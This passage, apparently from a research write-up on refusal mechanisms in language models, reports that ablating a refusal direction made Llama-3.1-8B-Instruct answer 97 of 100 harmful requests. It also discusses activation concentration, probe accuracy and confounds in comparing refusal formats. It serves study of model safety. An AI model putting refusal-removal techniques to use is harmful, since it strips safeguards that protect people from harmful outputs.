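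Another informal experiment compared these approaches in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing layer 12's direction at every layer led the model to give harmful answers to 97 of 100 requests. Removing each layer's own direction also gave 97, and doing so at every layer except 12 gave 98. The intervention therefore works without layer 12, but this doesn't show that the other 31 layers support refusal independently. A signal that passes through layer 12 also reaches layer 13, where removing a similar direction would block it.

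The choice of token can make refusal look more concentrated instead. Reblitz-Richardson measured the spread of activations with the participation ratio, which for variances $\lambda_i$ along perpendicular directions is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If ten variances are equal, the ratio is 10. In four models, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the formatting token just before the answer. It was more than 33 at content tokens in the three models with a reported comparison. Most studies of refusal read activations at or near such a formatting token, so part of the concentration they find may be due to the token's position rather than to refusal.

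Probe accuracy also depends on the prompts. Winninger found that linear probes on Qwen3-8B were more than 95% accurate on a narrow, mostly English set of prompts but much less accurate on the varied multilingual set. More varied requests may reveal directions that a narrow set misses. But an independent safety classifier agreed with the labels on only about 82% of the multilingual pairs, compared with 91% of the English ones, so translation errors could make harm look harder to separate than it is.

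### Comparing two released models

Suppose one released model gives stock refusals that a single ablation removes, and another gives long refusals that persist after one. If the models also differ in base model, data and training method, we can't conclude that length caused the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found different patterns in Llama, Gemma and Qwen even after matched fine-tuning.

A comparison of formats needs several training runs per format, even if it starts from one base model and changes nothing else. Among Chang and colleagues' four copies of the second base model, differences in the order of the training examples and the resulting choice of direction moved the result of ablation by 18 percentage points. That is about as large as the gap between Labunets' copies with 8 and 16 openings. The models and measures differ, but with only one run per format, the gap between Labunets'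 copies could be noise.

The much larger gap that Abu Shairah and colleagues reported is harder to explain this way. Each extended model had the same pretraining, size and architecture as the standard model it came from.
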